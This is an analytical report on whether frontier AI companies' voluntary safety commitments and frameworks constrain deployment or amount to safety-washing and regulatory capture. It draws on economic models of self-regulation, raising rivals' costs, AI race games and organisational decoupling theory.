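# Safety-Washing and Regulatory Capture in Frontier AI Governance: Whether Safety Measures Constrain or Entrench Deployment

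## What the claim says and what would show it

Safety-washing and regulatory capture are two accusations that critics bring against the way companies and governments manage the risks of advanced AI. The companies at the centre of the dispute, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among them. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, have published policies on what they will do if they find any, and have increasingly spoken up for regulation. According to the critics, all this makes the continued deployment of ever stronger models look acceptable while constraining very little, and it may also head off stricter laws or load costs onto smaller competitors. Defenders answer that the measures do change what companies do and that they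 prepare the ground for law. (Deployment here means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or to the company's own staff.)

The accusation combines several logically independent claims. A company could keep every promise it made and still gain from rules that ruin its rivals, or it could badly mislead the public without affecting legislation. The claims therefore have to be separated before any evidence can count for or against them.

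### The promises and the policies

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a company to keep. Several developers made the first important set of these at the White House in July 2023. The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy). They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and prioritize research on societal risks. Eighth, they promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges".

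None of the eight items requires a company to hold back a model, whatever its red-teamers find, and one item is a promise to deploy. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

The commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 go further. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), read here in AGORA's archive copy, commits each company to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework must contain thresholds, levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates it. A threshold might be that a model gives a layperson substantial help in making a biological weapon. If a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold, it commits "not to develop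 or deploy a model or system at all", a real promise to stop that the White House text lacks. But the company sets the threshold itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and also judges whether the remaining risk stays below it. The signatories also renewed the promise to deploy and reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explain the change in public.

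*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares companies' safety frameworks. These include conditions for halting development and deployment, and evaluations that try to draw out everything a model can do, typically before deployment, during training and after release. The companies also said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which falls short of putting it in place.

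The main steps so far:

- July 2023: Developers make the first voluntary commitments at the White House.
- By November 2023: Companies publish safety policies ahead of a summit in Britain, as announced in the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise thresholds and safety frameworks in Seoul.
- 2025: Twelve companies publish or update frameworks, by the count of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.
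- 2025–2026: A few jurisdictions turn some of these practices into the first binding laws.
- September 2026: The US president and six technology companies sign the White House Accord, which is again voluntary.

### Safety-washing

"Safetywashing" is a play on "greenwashing." Scholl's blog post *Safetywashing*, which proposed the term for a growing problem in AI, opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that feature the preserve. Scholl took the story from a book evidently hostile to Chevron and warned readers that the account might be misleading. The word may be older than the post, since one commenter recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

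Scholl's other example is more useful for AI because it is less damning. Hotels put up signs asking guests not to have their towels washed every day. Scholl guessed that the signs do slightly more good than harm to the environment, and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. Yet hotels would probably care less about wasted water if water and power were cheaper. So a practice can count as washing even if it does some good and nobody lied, because it makes the company look greener than it is.

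Safety-washing means presenting a product, practice or company as safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. A developer could do this using only true statements, for example by featuring its safety team in every interview while giving the team no say over releases. The definition does not depend on motive, but an accuser has to show both what the audience came to believe and what is true. Scholl's own AI example shows how easy it is to skip the second step. A start-up called its plan to train models to operate every software interface in the world the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl reasonably suspected that the project did harm, but he knew of the company's plans only from its website and conceded that he might be missing something, so his evidence supports little more than suspicion.

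### Regulatory capture

Capture concerns rules and regulators. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry generally acquires regulation, and that regulators design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought industries ask the state for rules instead of money because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the gain. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

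Later scholars added more mechanisms of capture. The models reviewed in *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) include revolving doors (officials moving between the agency and the industry), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure. None of these requires a bribe, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies the theory to a possible AI regulator, likewise stresses that capture need not be corrupt.

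With an idea this broad, one can find capture anywhere, because every rule benefits someone, and whoever benefits had a motive. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore propose a stricter definition: capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the law or in how officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture should then do three things: state what the public interest is, in a form that others could refute; show that policy moved away from it; and show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think it is far more common for people to see capture where there is none.

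Capture can move policy in opposite directions. Stigler was concerned with rules that shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or weakly enforced. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than capture that creates entry barriers.

Critics of AI companies allege both, but the two allegations are hard to reconcile because a rule too weak to constrain anyone is unlikely to put a start-up out of business. Both can be true of the same law only if it requires a lot that is expensive for a small firm (reports, audits, legal staff) but little that would lower the risk. The two allegations also tend to lead to opposite remedies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain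 them, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law. Someone worried about corrosive capture would want stronger rules. Carpenter and Moss argue that capture doesn't always justify abolishing a rule. In what they call weak capture, an industry has shaped a rule in its own favor, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it.

A company's own safety framework is not regulation, so strictly speaking nobody can capture it. Capture becomes possible once a law refers to these frameworks, as some legislation now does, because the state then judges the company against a document the company wrote. This gives the company an opportunity and a motive to write lenient commitments, but it doesn't show that the company has done so.

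### Five questions

The accusation as a whole comes down to five questions, each of which needs its own comparison.

1. Did the measure change what the company did? The right comparison is with what the same company would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to use stand-ins: the company's practice before and after it signed, similar companies that did not sign, or records of a release that a threshold held up. Good compliance is not an answer, because a company that promises only what it had already planned will keep every promise and change nothing. Loose wording can defeat the comparison altogether. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found the commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company has kept them.

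2. Did the measure give outsiders a false picture? Here one compares what some definite audience (customers, legislators, recruits) believes after hearing of the measure with what tests or internal documents show. This is the question of safety-washing proper. A useless safeguard that the company honestly describes as experimental does not qualify, and a useful one that the company oversells does.

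3. Did the measure displace a stronger rule? Displacement is the weakening, delay or prevention of a stronger rule because a weaker measure already exists. The idea is old. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up a federal railroad commission, since the commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer predicted. For AI, the comparison is with the law that would have passed had the weaker measure not existed, and this requires a stronger rule with a realistic chance of passing, plus some sign that the weaker measure cost it support. The mere absence of a law shows little, because legislatures fail to pass laws for many reasons.

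4. Did the measure burden rivals more than the leading firms? Economists call the strategy raising rivals' costs. One would compare the cost of compliance as a share of revenue for large and small developers, and then look at whether fewer newcomers reach the market. The answer has no bearing on whether the measure works. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports, the economist Sam Peltzman observed that even rules with good effects on health or safety can hold back competition: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators can. Nor do the largest firms always win. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, Stigler found, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms carry more weight in politics than in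 the market.

5. Did the measure enlarge deployment by making it acceptable? This report calls the effect entrenchment: a safety measure makes current deployment more accepted, larger or harder to restrict. The comparison is with how widely, and how soon, people would have used the model without the measure. Demand for AI has grown for many other reasons, so a rise in use after a safety announcement proves nothing by itself. Governments have openly counted public acceptance as a benefit. In the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, officials who were urging companies to publish their policies argued that transparency can increase public trust. They had a point. If a safeguard really does make a product safe, people ought to use the product more, and so a yes to this question is not yet a criticism.

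The charge that safety measures entrench deployment without constraining it holds only if the answer to the question about the company's conduct is no and the answer to the question about deployment is yes. A charge of capture requires a yes to the question about displacement or the one about rivals, along with the evidence of intent and public harm that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

### One invented case

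Suppose a company builds a filter that blocks requests for help making pathogens. Its engineers are sincere, and the company delays the model's launch by six weeks to get the filter right. Outside testers confirm that it stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests that used to succeed, and the company publishes that figure, including the five that get through. A government department that had refused to buy the model without such a filter then signs a large contract.

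The filter changed what the company did and misled nobody. It also expanded deployment, since there would be no contract without it. Whether it displaced a stronger rule depends on facts missing from the story, such as whether a legislator dropped a bill after learning about the filter. The effect on rivals depends on whether the department now requires the same filter from every bidder and how much a small developer would have to pay for one.

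If the managers cared nothing about pathogens and approved the filter only to win the contract, every answer would stay the same, because the filter would still stop 95 requests in 100. Motive would matter for a charge of capture. It would also matter for a forecast, because the company, like the hotel with cheap water, might let the filter lapse once the contract ends. If instead the filter stopped almost nothing and the company still advertised 95 per cent, the public would be misled. The department, believing the figure, would sign the same contract, and deployment would grow as much as it would with a working filter.

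Even with the good filter, total risk could rise or fall. Suppose 100 dangerous requests per million succeeded before, and five succeed now. If the contract and the good publicity multiply use of the model by ten, with the same mix of requests, the number that succeed falls from 100 to 50. If use grows thirtyfold, the number rises to 150. The break-even point is twentyfold growth. The filter also doesn't reduce dangers other than pathogens, and those grow with use from the first day of the contract.

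## Economic models of self-regulation and capture

Economists worked out most of these effects long before frontier AI existed, usually with polluting factories in mind. Their models describe the conditions under which a voluntary measure would replace a law at the public's expense, a costly rule would favor large firms, a safer product would do more harm in total, or a promise would slow down a race. The models cannot establish what any company has done.

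### Volunteering to keep a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat a political campaign as a kind of market entry. The public campaigns for a law only if it expects the law to be worth more than the campaign would cost. Firms anticipate this and act first by adopting a voluntary measure good enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile. They deter the public by making it better off, whereas in the usual account of market entry an incumbent deters a newcomer by worsening its prospects.

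Suppose a strict rule is worth 100 to the public and costs its supporters 40 to pass. If the firms do nothing, the supporters campaign for the rule and end up 60 ahead. If the firms first adopt a voluntary measure worth 60, the rule would add only 40, which is what the campaign would cost, so no one campaigns. The public ends up with a net 60 either way. A measure worth 50 would not prevent the campaign, because the rule would add another 50 at a cost of 40. The firms come out ahead if their own measure costs them less than the rule and the fight over it.

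How much firms have to offer depends on how hard the law is to pass. If the campaign cost 70, a measure worth 30 would be enough, and if it cost 100, the firms could do nothing. Dickinson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's point that voters who each have a small stake organise less well than an industry with a large one. In this model, campaigns are therefore expensive and small concessions are enough to prevent a law. It also follows that firms should do more when the threat of a law grows. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that firms released less as membership rose. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* suggest that modest voluntary programmes reduce public support for a law.

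None of this hurts the public as long as people know what the voluntary measure is worth. Suppose they believe it is worth 60 but it delivers 20. They still don't campaign, so they end up with 20. Had they known the true figure, they would have spent 40 to gain another 80, leaving them with 60. Their false belief therefore causes a loss of 40. To show that a safety framework hurt the public, a critic has to show both that it reduced pressure on legislators and that people overrated it.

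The example also assumes that the measure lasts. If the 60 is 6 a year for ten years and the firms drop the measure after three, the public has received only 18, and whoever wanted the law has to start organising again, perhaps at a worse moment. Lyon (2003) is more optimistic in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. He argues that activists who did not campaign still have the resources they saved and can press for a law later if the firms disappoint them. They may even get a stronger law by building on what the firms have already done. That seems right if the activists are still around and can see that the firms have fallen short.

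Lyon is more worried about voluntary programmes run by governments. An industry tends to regulate itself when a law is looming, whereas American government programmes have tended to appear after a law has failed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, dropped it by June after fierce resistance, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. An industry that expects such benefits when a law fails will fight the law harder. If the law would cost it 50, it will spend up to 50 to defeat it, but if defeat also brings good publicity and technical help worth 10, it will spend up to 60. Lyon also describes a scheme with the opposite effect, which promised firms credit for early emissions cuts, redeemable only if a later law made cuts compulsory. This gave those firms a reason to want the law. Governments hosted both the White House and the Seoul commitments,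 so Lyon's account of government programmes may fit AI better than a model of industry self-regulation.

In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms profit from letting socially minded employees fix social problems. Some firms therefore lobby for inefficient rules and then take credit for behaving better than the rules require. Whether corporate responsibility raises or lowers welfare in the model depends on how much political capture costs.

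### Rules that cost rivals more

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. In their model, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of small firms. A rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms, so they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Raising rivals' costs requires no losses up front, unlike a price war, and it works even if every rival survives. They noted that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm virtually nothing.

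Their condition can be written as

$$\frac{\Delta MC_F}{1+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_S}} > \Delta AC_D$$

where $\Delta MC_F$ is the rise in the small firms' cost of one more unit, $\Delta AC_D$ the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, $\sigma$ the dominant firm's market share, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_S$ the elasticities of demand and of the small firms' supply (the percentage by which each responds to a 1 per cent change in price). The left side is the rise in price. Take a demand elasticity of 1, a supply elasticity of 2 and a rule that adds $10 to the small firms' unit cost. If the dominant firm has 80 per cent of the market, the price rises by about $2.90. If it has 40 per cent, the price rises by about $5.50.

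A firm that already has most of the market gains the least from hurting its remaining competitors. This is a problem for the claim that frontier developers want regulation to crush start-ups, since very small firms barely affect the price a large one can charge. A developer would gain much more from a rule that hurt a rival of its own size or kept a future one from emerging.

The traditional theory of raising rivals' costs is about variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, but much of the cost of a safety audit is fixed. Suppose a mandatory audit costs every firm $5 million a year. A developer with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.05 per cent of it, and one with $50 million pays 10 per cent. The audit doesn't change what the small firm spends on serving one more customer, so while it stays in business it has no reason to sell less or charge more. The large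 developer therefore gains only if the small one leaves or others decide not to start. If the small firm used to earn 8 per cent on its sales, the audit turns a $4 million profit into a $1 million loss, and the firm will probably leave. The large developer then recovers its own $5 million if it picks up $12.5 million of the lost sales at a 40 per cent margin.

An exemption for small developers would prevent this, at least for a while. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a fixed technical threshold set at today's frontier will later cover a much broader range of models, including those of firms that may be unable to comply.

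A rule that raises rivals' costs doesn't necessarily hurt customers. Salop and Scheffman accept that if the rule makes the product more desirable, buyers can be better off even at a higher price. An audit that catches dangerous models might have this effect, but one that produces only paperwork raises costs and prices without benefiting buyers.

The economist Bruce Yandle used the name "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions whose members want the same rule for different reasons. The name comes from supporters of bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted less competition for their own Sunday sales. Lyon retells another case from Ackerman and Hassler's book *Clean Coal, Dirty Air*. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal and western environmentalists won a rule requiring every new coal-fired plant to install scrubbers,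 which remove sulfur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Western producers of low-sulfur coal lost their cost advantage as a result. A limit on sulfur emissions would have let plants comply by burning cleaner coal.

The form of the rule was therefore more informative than the list of its supporters, and one can assess AI rules the same way. If a large developer and a group of worried researchers back the same bill, their support is little indication of whether the bill is good. But if the bill requires every developer, including those whose models pose little risk, to follow one expensive procedure, it is fair to ask who benefits from that requirement.

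A company can also raise its rivals' costs by volunteering for a restriction that regulators then impose on the whole industry. In the late 1980s DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired and its margins were thin, but it was well ahead in developing substitutes. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999, and two years later the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. Lyon thinks DuPont's offer persuaded regulators that a ban would be affordable, and that DuPont gained more from the ban than anyone else. He also thinks the environmental benefit probably outweighed any loss of competition.

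DuPont's voluntary measure led to a stricter law, the opposite of what happens in the forestalling model. Lyon attributes the difference to motive. Firms acting together usually want to protect themselves from regulation, whereas a firm acting alone may want an advantage over its rivals. On that reasoning, a pledge that the whole AI industry signs is more likely to displace a law than is a demanding safeguard that one developer adopts and its rivals would struggle to match.

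### When safety increases use

In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safety devices in cars had failed to reduce road deaths, because drivers who felt protected took more risks. He thought some of the danger had moved from the people inside the cars to pedestrians. Critics have since disputed the size of the effect, but the logic is sound. It also applies to AI, since people may trust a safer model with riskier work, and more people may use it.

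If harm per use halves and use triples, total harm rises by half. Total harm rises only if use more than doubles. Benefits also grow with use. Suppose one use is worth 10 to the user and causes 4 in harm, for a net gain of 6. After the improvement there are three uses, each worth 10 and causing 2 in harm, so the net gain is 24 even though total harm has risen from 4 to 6. Whether that is an improvement depends on who suffers the harm. Users who bear it themselves are better off overall, but if it falls on strangers, they suffer half again as much harm as before while the users keep the benefit.

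Where users bear the harm, it works like part of the price, so a safeguard that reduces it can increase use. Suppose expected harm makes up a fifth of the full cost of a use, and a safeguard halves that harm. The full cost then falls by a tenth. Use would have to double to cancel the reduction in harm, which would require an elasticity of demand of about 6.6, when economists call anything above 1 elastic. Among ordinary customers, then, a safeguard should usually reduce total harm. Increased use is a greater concern with an all-or-nothing buyer, like the department that insisted on a pathogen filter, because a small improvement can then lead to much more use at once.

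Better safety research can also lead laboratories to develop AI faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, the race ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the laboratories kept to their old pace, that figure would fall to 63 per cent. But the laboratories respond by moving computing power into capability research, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain, so better safety research still lowered the risk every time. The percentages describe an invented scenario, but most of the benefit survived even with a high level of danger and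 a strong incentive to race.

### Races and promises

Game theory can help determine whether a promise changes what a company does, since the company's best course depends on what its rivals do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which require time and money, or skips them and moves $s$ times as fast. A developer that skips them runs a risk $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

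When the prize is large enough, only $s$ and $p_r$ matter. Two careful developers split the prize, as do two careless ones, but the careless ones get there $s$ times as fast and each keeps its share only with probability $1-p_r$. Both are therefore better off being careful if $s(1-p_r) < 1$, that is, if $p_r > 1 - 1/s$. This condition isn't enough to make them careful, because a careful developer loses to a careless one. Against one opponent of each kind, a careful developer collects half a prize in total (a tie and a loss), while a careless one collects one and a half (a win and a tie), $s$ times as fast but with the same risk of losing it. Developers therefore tend towards being careful without any help only if $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$.

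Han and colleagues use $s = 1.5$. At that value, if the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, both developers do better by skipping precautions, and they skip them. If the risk is above 78 per cent, both take precautions without being told to. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they face a dilemma because both would be better off taking precautions but end up skipping them.

A regulator could punish everyone who skips precautions. This helps in the dilemma zone, but if punishment is easy to impose and severe, it also deters risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where developers are right, by their own standards, to take risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They propose instead to let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and to punish only those who sign it and then break it. They simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. At low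 risk, most developers declined to sign and took their risks openly. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the developers who did best were those who signed the agreement, kept it and punished partners who broke it. At high risk, developers were careful without any agreement.

The agreement works partly because it is conditional. The successful signers take precautions only when their partner has also signed, and otherwise race as recklessly as anyone, so a developer gains no head start on them by refusing to sign. A competitor clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without it, has a similar structure. In the model, the condition discourages developers from refusing to sign, but a real company could also use a competitor clause as an excuse to relax its safeguards.

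The commitments also depend on punishment to work. "Voluntary" in the title means that nobody has to sign, but those who do face sanctions if they break their commitments. When punishment was inefficient, cheats appeared who signed in order to exploit careful partners. A public promise without sanctions looks more like that case than the one in which commitments succeeded. Han and colleagues suggest that a loss of reputation might serve as the punishment, but outsiders must then be able to tell when a company has broken its word, which is difficult with commitments as vague as many of the current ones.

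In this model, Han and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. When they call carelessness "collectively preferred" at low risk, the collective includes only developers. If disasters could also hurt bystanders, the low-risk range in which society should leave developers alone would shrink.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) partly change that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can sustain "pacing", which means staying level with safety, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria.

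Firms trade growth against survival. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and that firms pacing themselves for safety advance half as fast. Pacing then reduces growth by about 5 points a year, so two evenly matched firms prefer pacing together to racing together only if racing brings a chance of disaster equivalent to at least 5 per cent a year. In the middle range, where each firm wants to do what the other does, a promise to pace might help even without a penalty for breaking it, because each firm would have a better idea of what to expect from the other.

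Gan is more pessimistic about such promises. In Gan's model of a race among three laboratories, each bears only a third of the danger it adds and gains customers by arriving early. Each would therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay added 33 times as much safety as would justify it under a rule binding all three. If one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the common rule. A voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold, since every signatory would gain by speeding up again. Gan adds that safety audits that do not limit speed, like those in the White House Accord, can lower the risk but do not slow the race.

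Much of this disagreement comes from one modelling choice. In Gan's model, each laboratory picks a constant share of research and sticks to it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Gan concedes that strategies that change over time could alter the result. A promise to slow down therefore has some chance of holding without government involvement if companies can see each other's progress, and much less if they can't. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A commitment to disclose what internal models can do might therefore be more valuable than it appears.

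The strength of a commitment also matters, because a weak requirement can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a chain in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it to a special purpose. If a regulator sets the second company a minimum below the level of safety the two would have reached without regulation, the first may change its plans because it can count on the second to supply at least that minimum. The finished product can then be less safe than it would have been without the rule. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't have this effect. The result concerns binding rules, but it is a reason to check whether a standard of any kind requires more than companies already do.

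Finally, the models differ over who bears the losses from an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that the provider of a model is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct loss of reputation, so the losses fall only on the firms that build on the model. The provider then has reason to invest in safety only as far as those firms will pay for it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would lose everything in a disaster, so they have reason to invest even if customers will not pay for safety. The choice between these assumptions does much to determine whether one concludes that companies can be left to regulate themselves.

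### Numbers that the models need

In Han and colleagues' model, whether developers should be free to skip precautions can depend on how much faster this makes them, which no one has measured. If skipping precautions carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk falls in the low zone and developers should be free to take it. If it makes them only 1.1 times as fast, the dilemma zone begins at 9 per cent and the same risk calls for an agreement with sanctions. Companies could estimate the speed gain from their own records by counting the weeks that safety work added to past releases. The risk is much harder to estimate, and Han and colleagues admit that the technology may already be in wide use by the time people know what the risk is.

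Gan's results rest on a similar guess. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 per cent, which shrinks the gap between racing and a common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but the model cannot reproduce its baseline assumption that laboratories devote half their computing power to research if the figure is below about 12 per cent. Gan argues that the relevant figure should be higher than the surveys suggest because it is conditional on a full-speed race. This may be right, but it is still an argument about a forecast.

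Some models cannot show whether a company's own safety spending achieves anything, because they assume that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Fudenberg and Koh make this assumption. So does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race, which also assumes two identical players and lists both simplifications among its limits. Real decision-makers also may not play as the equations require. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which the unsafe move is always faster and the risk takes effect only at the end. Its main finding is that people vary more in how they play than language models do.

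Applying the forestalling model requires political facts more than technical ones: how close a bill came to passing, what its supporters would have spent, and what legislators believed the voluntary measure would achieve. Maxwell and colleagues studied chemical releases, which can be measured by weight. A researcher who wanted to repeat their test for AI would first have to find a comparable quantity to measure.

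## The argument that safety frameworks legitimise deployment

In the forestalling model, a voluntary measure hurts the public only if people overrate it. Critics of safety frameworks have an account of why people would:

1. Outsiders cannot inspect an AI model for danger, so they judge a developer by the procedures they can see.
2. Developers design those procedures.
3. The procedures let a developer keep building and releasing stronger models unless a specified warning sign appears.
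4. Regulators then adopt the procedures as the legal standard.

If this argument is right, developers choose the terms on which deployment comes to look responsible and eventually counts as lawful. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a promise, and a company that followed its framework exactly would probably reassure people more than one caught ignoring it.

The list also rests on the value judgement that a developer ought to show a model is safe before going ahead. Someone who would treat AI like ordinary software, which companies sell until it proves harmful, could accept every item and see nothing wrong. Evidence can't settle that disagreement, though it is relevant to the rest of the argument.

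### Judging by procedure

The idea that organisations adopt procedures for the sake of appearances long predates frontier AI. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that schools, hospitals and companies have many departments, programmes and written policies with little connection to their daily work because society comes to expect such structures of any proper organisation. An organisation gains support by adopting them whether or not they work, on this account, whereas the usual explanation was that they coordinate the work. Meyer and Rowan wrote that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

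The accepted structures often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the two apart. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and do not look too closely. Goals become vague. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Inspection becomes a ceremony. Accreditors and government agencies mostly go along with all this, because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking them. Meyer and Rowan did not consider any of this fraud. The shared assumption of good faith can even be the best way to get people to make an effort, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall.

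They expected decoupling mainly where output is hard to judge, a condition that frontier developers meet only in part. Customers can judge a model's coding ability by its results, but hardly any of them can test whether it would help a terrorist, so they have to judge its safety by the developer's safety levels and testing programmes. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give an example involving Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles and feedback from other AI systems. Documents from the European Parliament's archive unit said the method "ensures" that the model follows the rules, which suggests that officials assumed the method worked because they had been told how it was meant to work.

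Frontier developers do not entirely fit the theory of decoupled organisations, however. Meyer and Rowan predicted that such organisations would minimise inspection and avoid data on their own performance, whereas AI developers publish test results and invite outside testers in. A critic can reply that the testing is itself ceremonial, but then publishing results and hiding them would both confirm the theory, making it unfalsifiable. A better test is whether a bad result changes a release, and applying it requires records of actual releases. Experiments on voters and legislators are also needed to establish whether the procedures reassure outsiders.

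*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, mostly engineers, product managers and researchers. The interviews took place between February and July 2023. The interviewees could measure problems fairly freely but had little power to make product teams fix them. One, who had seen a fairness metric built into the company's system for testing product changes, said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major launch three months before it shipped and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

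The decoupling was only partial. Formal release reviews gave ethics staff more bargaining power. At some companies, product teams had to make essential changes before launch, and senior managers read the documentation closely enough to notice data that looked cherry-picked. Staff could also advance their work by presenting a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, but concerns that fitted neither description rarely got priority. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics". If such staff get some of their influence from the prospect of regulation, a company whose safety framework helped to keep regulation away would be weakening its own safety staff.

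It is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier safety teams. The eight companies sold business software or ran social media platforms, and most of the examples concern issues such as fairness and toxicity. Many interviewees also admitted that they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions, so they may have had more influence than they realised. A safety team with written authority to stop a release would be in a stronger position than any of the interviewees, provided it could use that authority in practice.

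### Scaling by default

The early argument centred on the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic announced in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet reliable enough to matter. Level 3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. Higher levels require better security and stricter checks before deployment.

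Yew and Judge suggest that frameworks like Anthropic's may do little to change current practice, and they quote the company's announcement that its policy "will not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". The quotation is accurate but leaves out relevant context. In the next sentence, Anthropic compares the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. One paragraph earlier, it explains that the policy implicitly requires a temporary pause in training if the company's models advance beyond its safety procedures. The policy also says that its commitments are mainly about future, more powerful models (Anthropic, 2023). The quoted sentence was therefore reassuring customers about products they already had, and it is poor evidence that the policy would not affect later ones.

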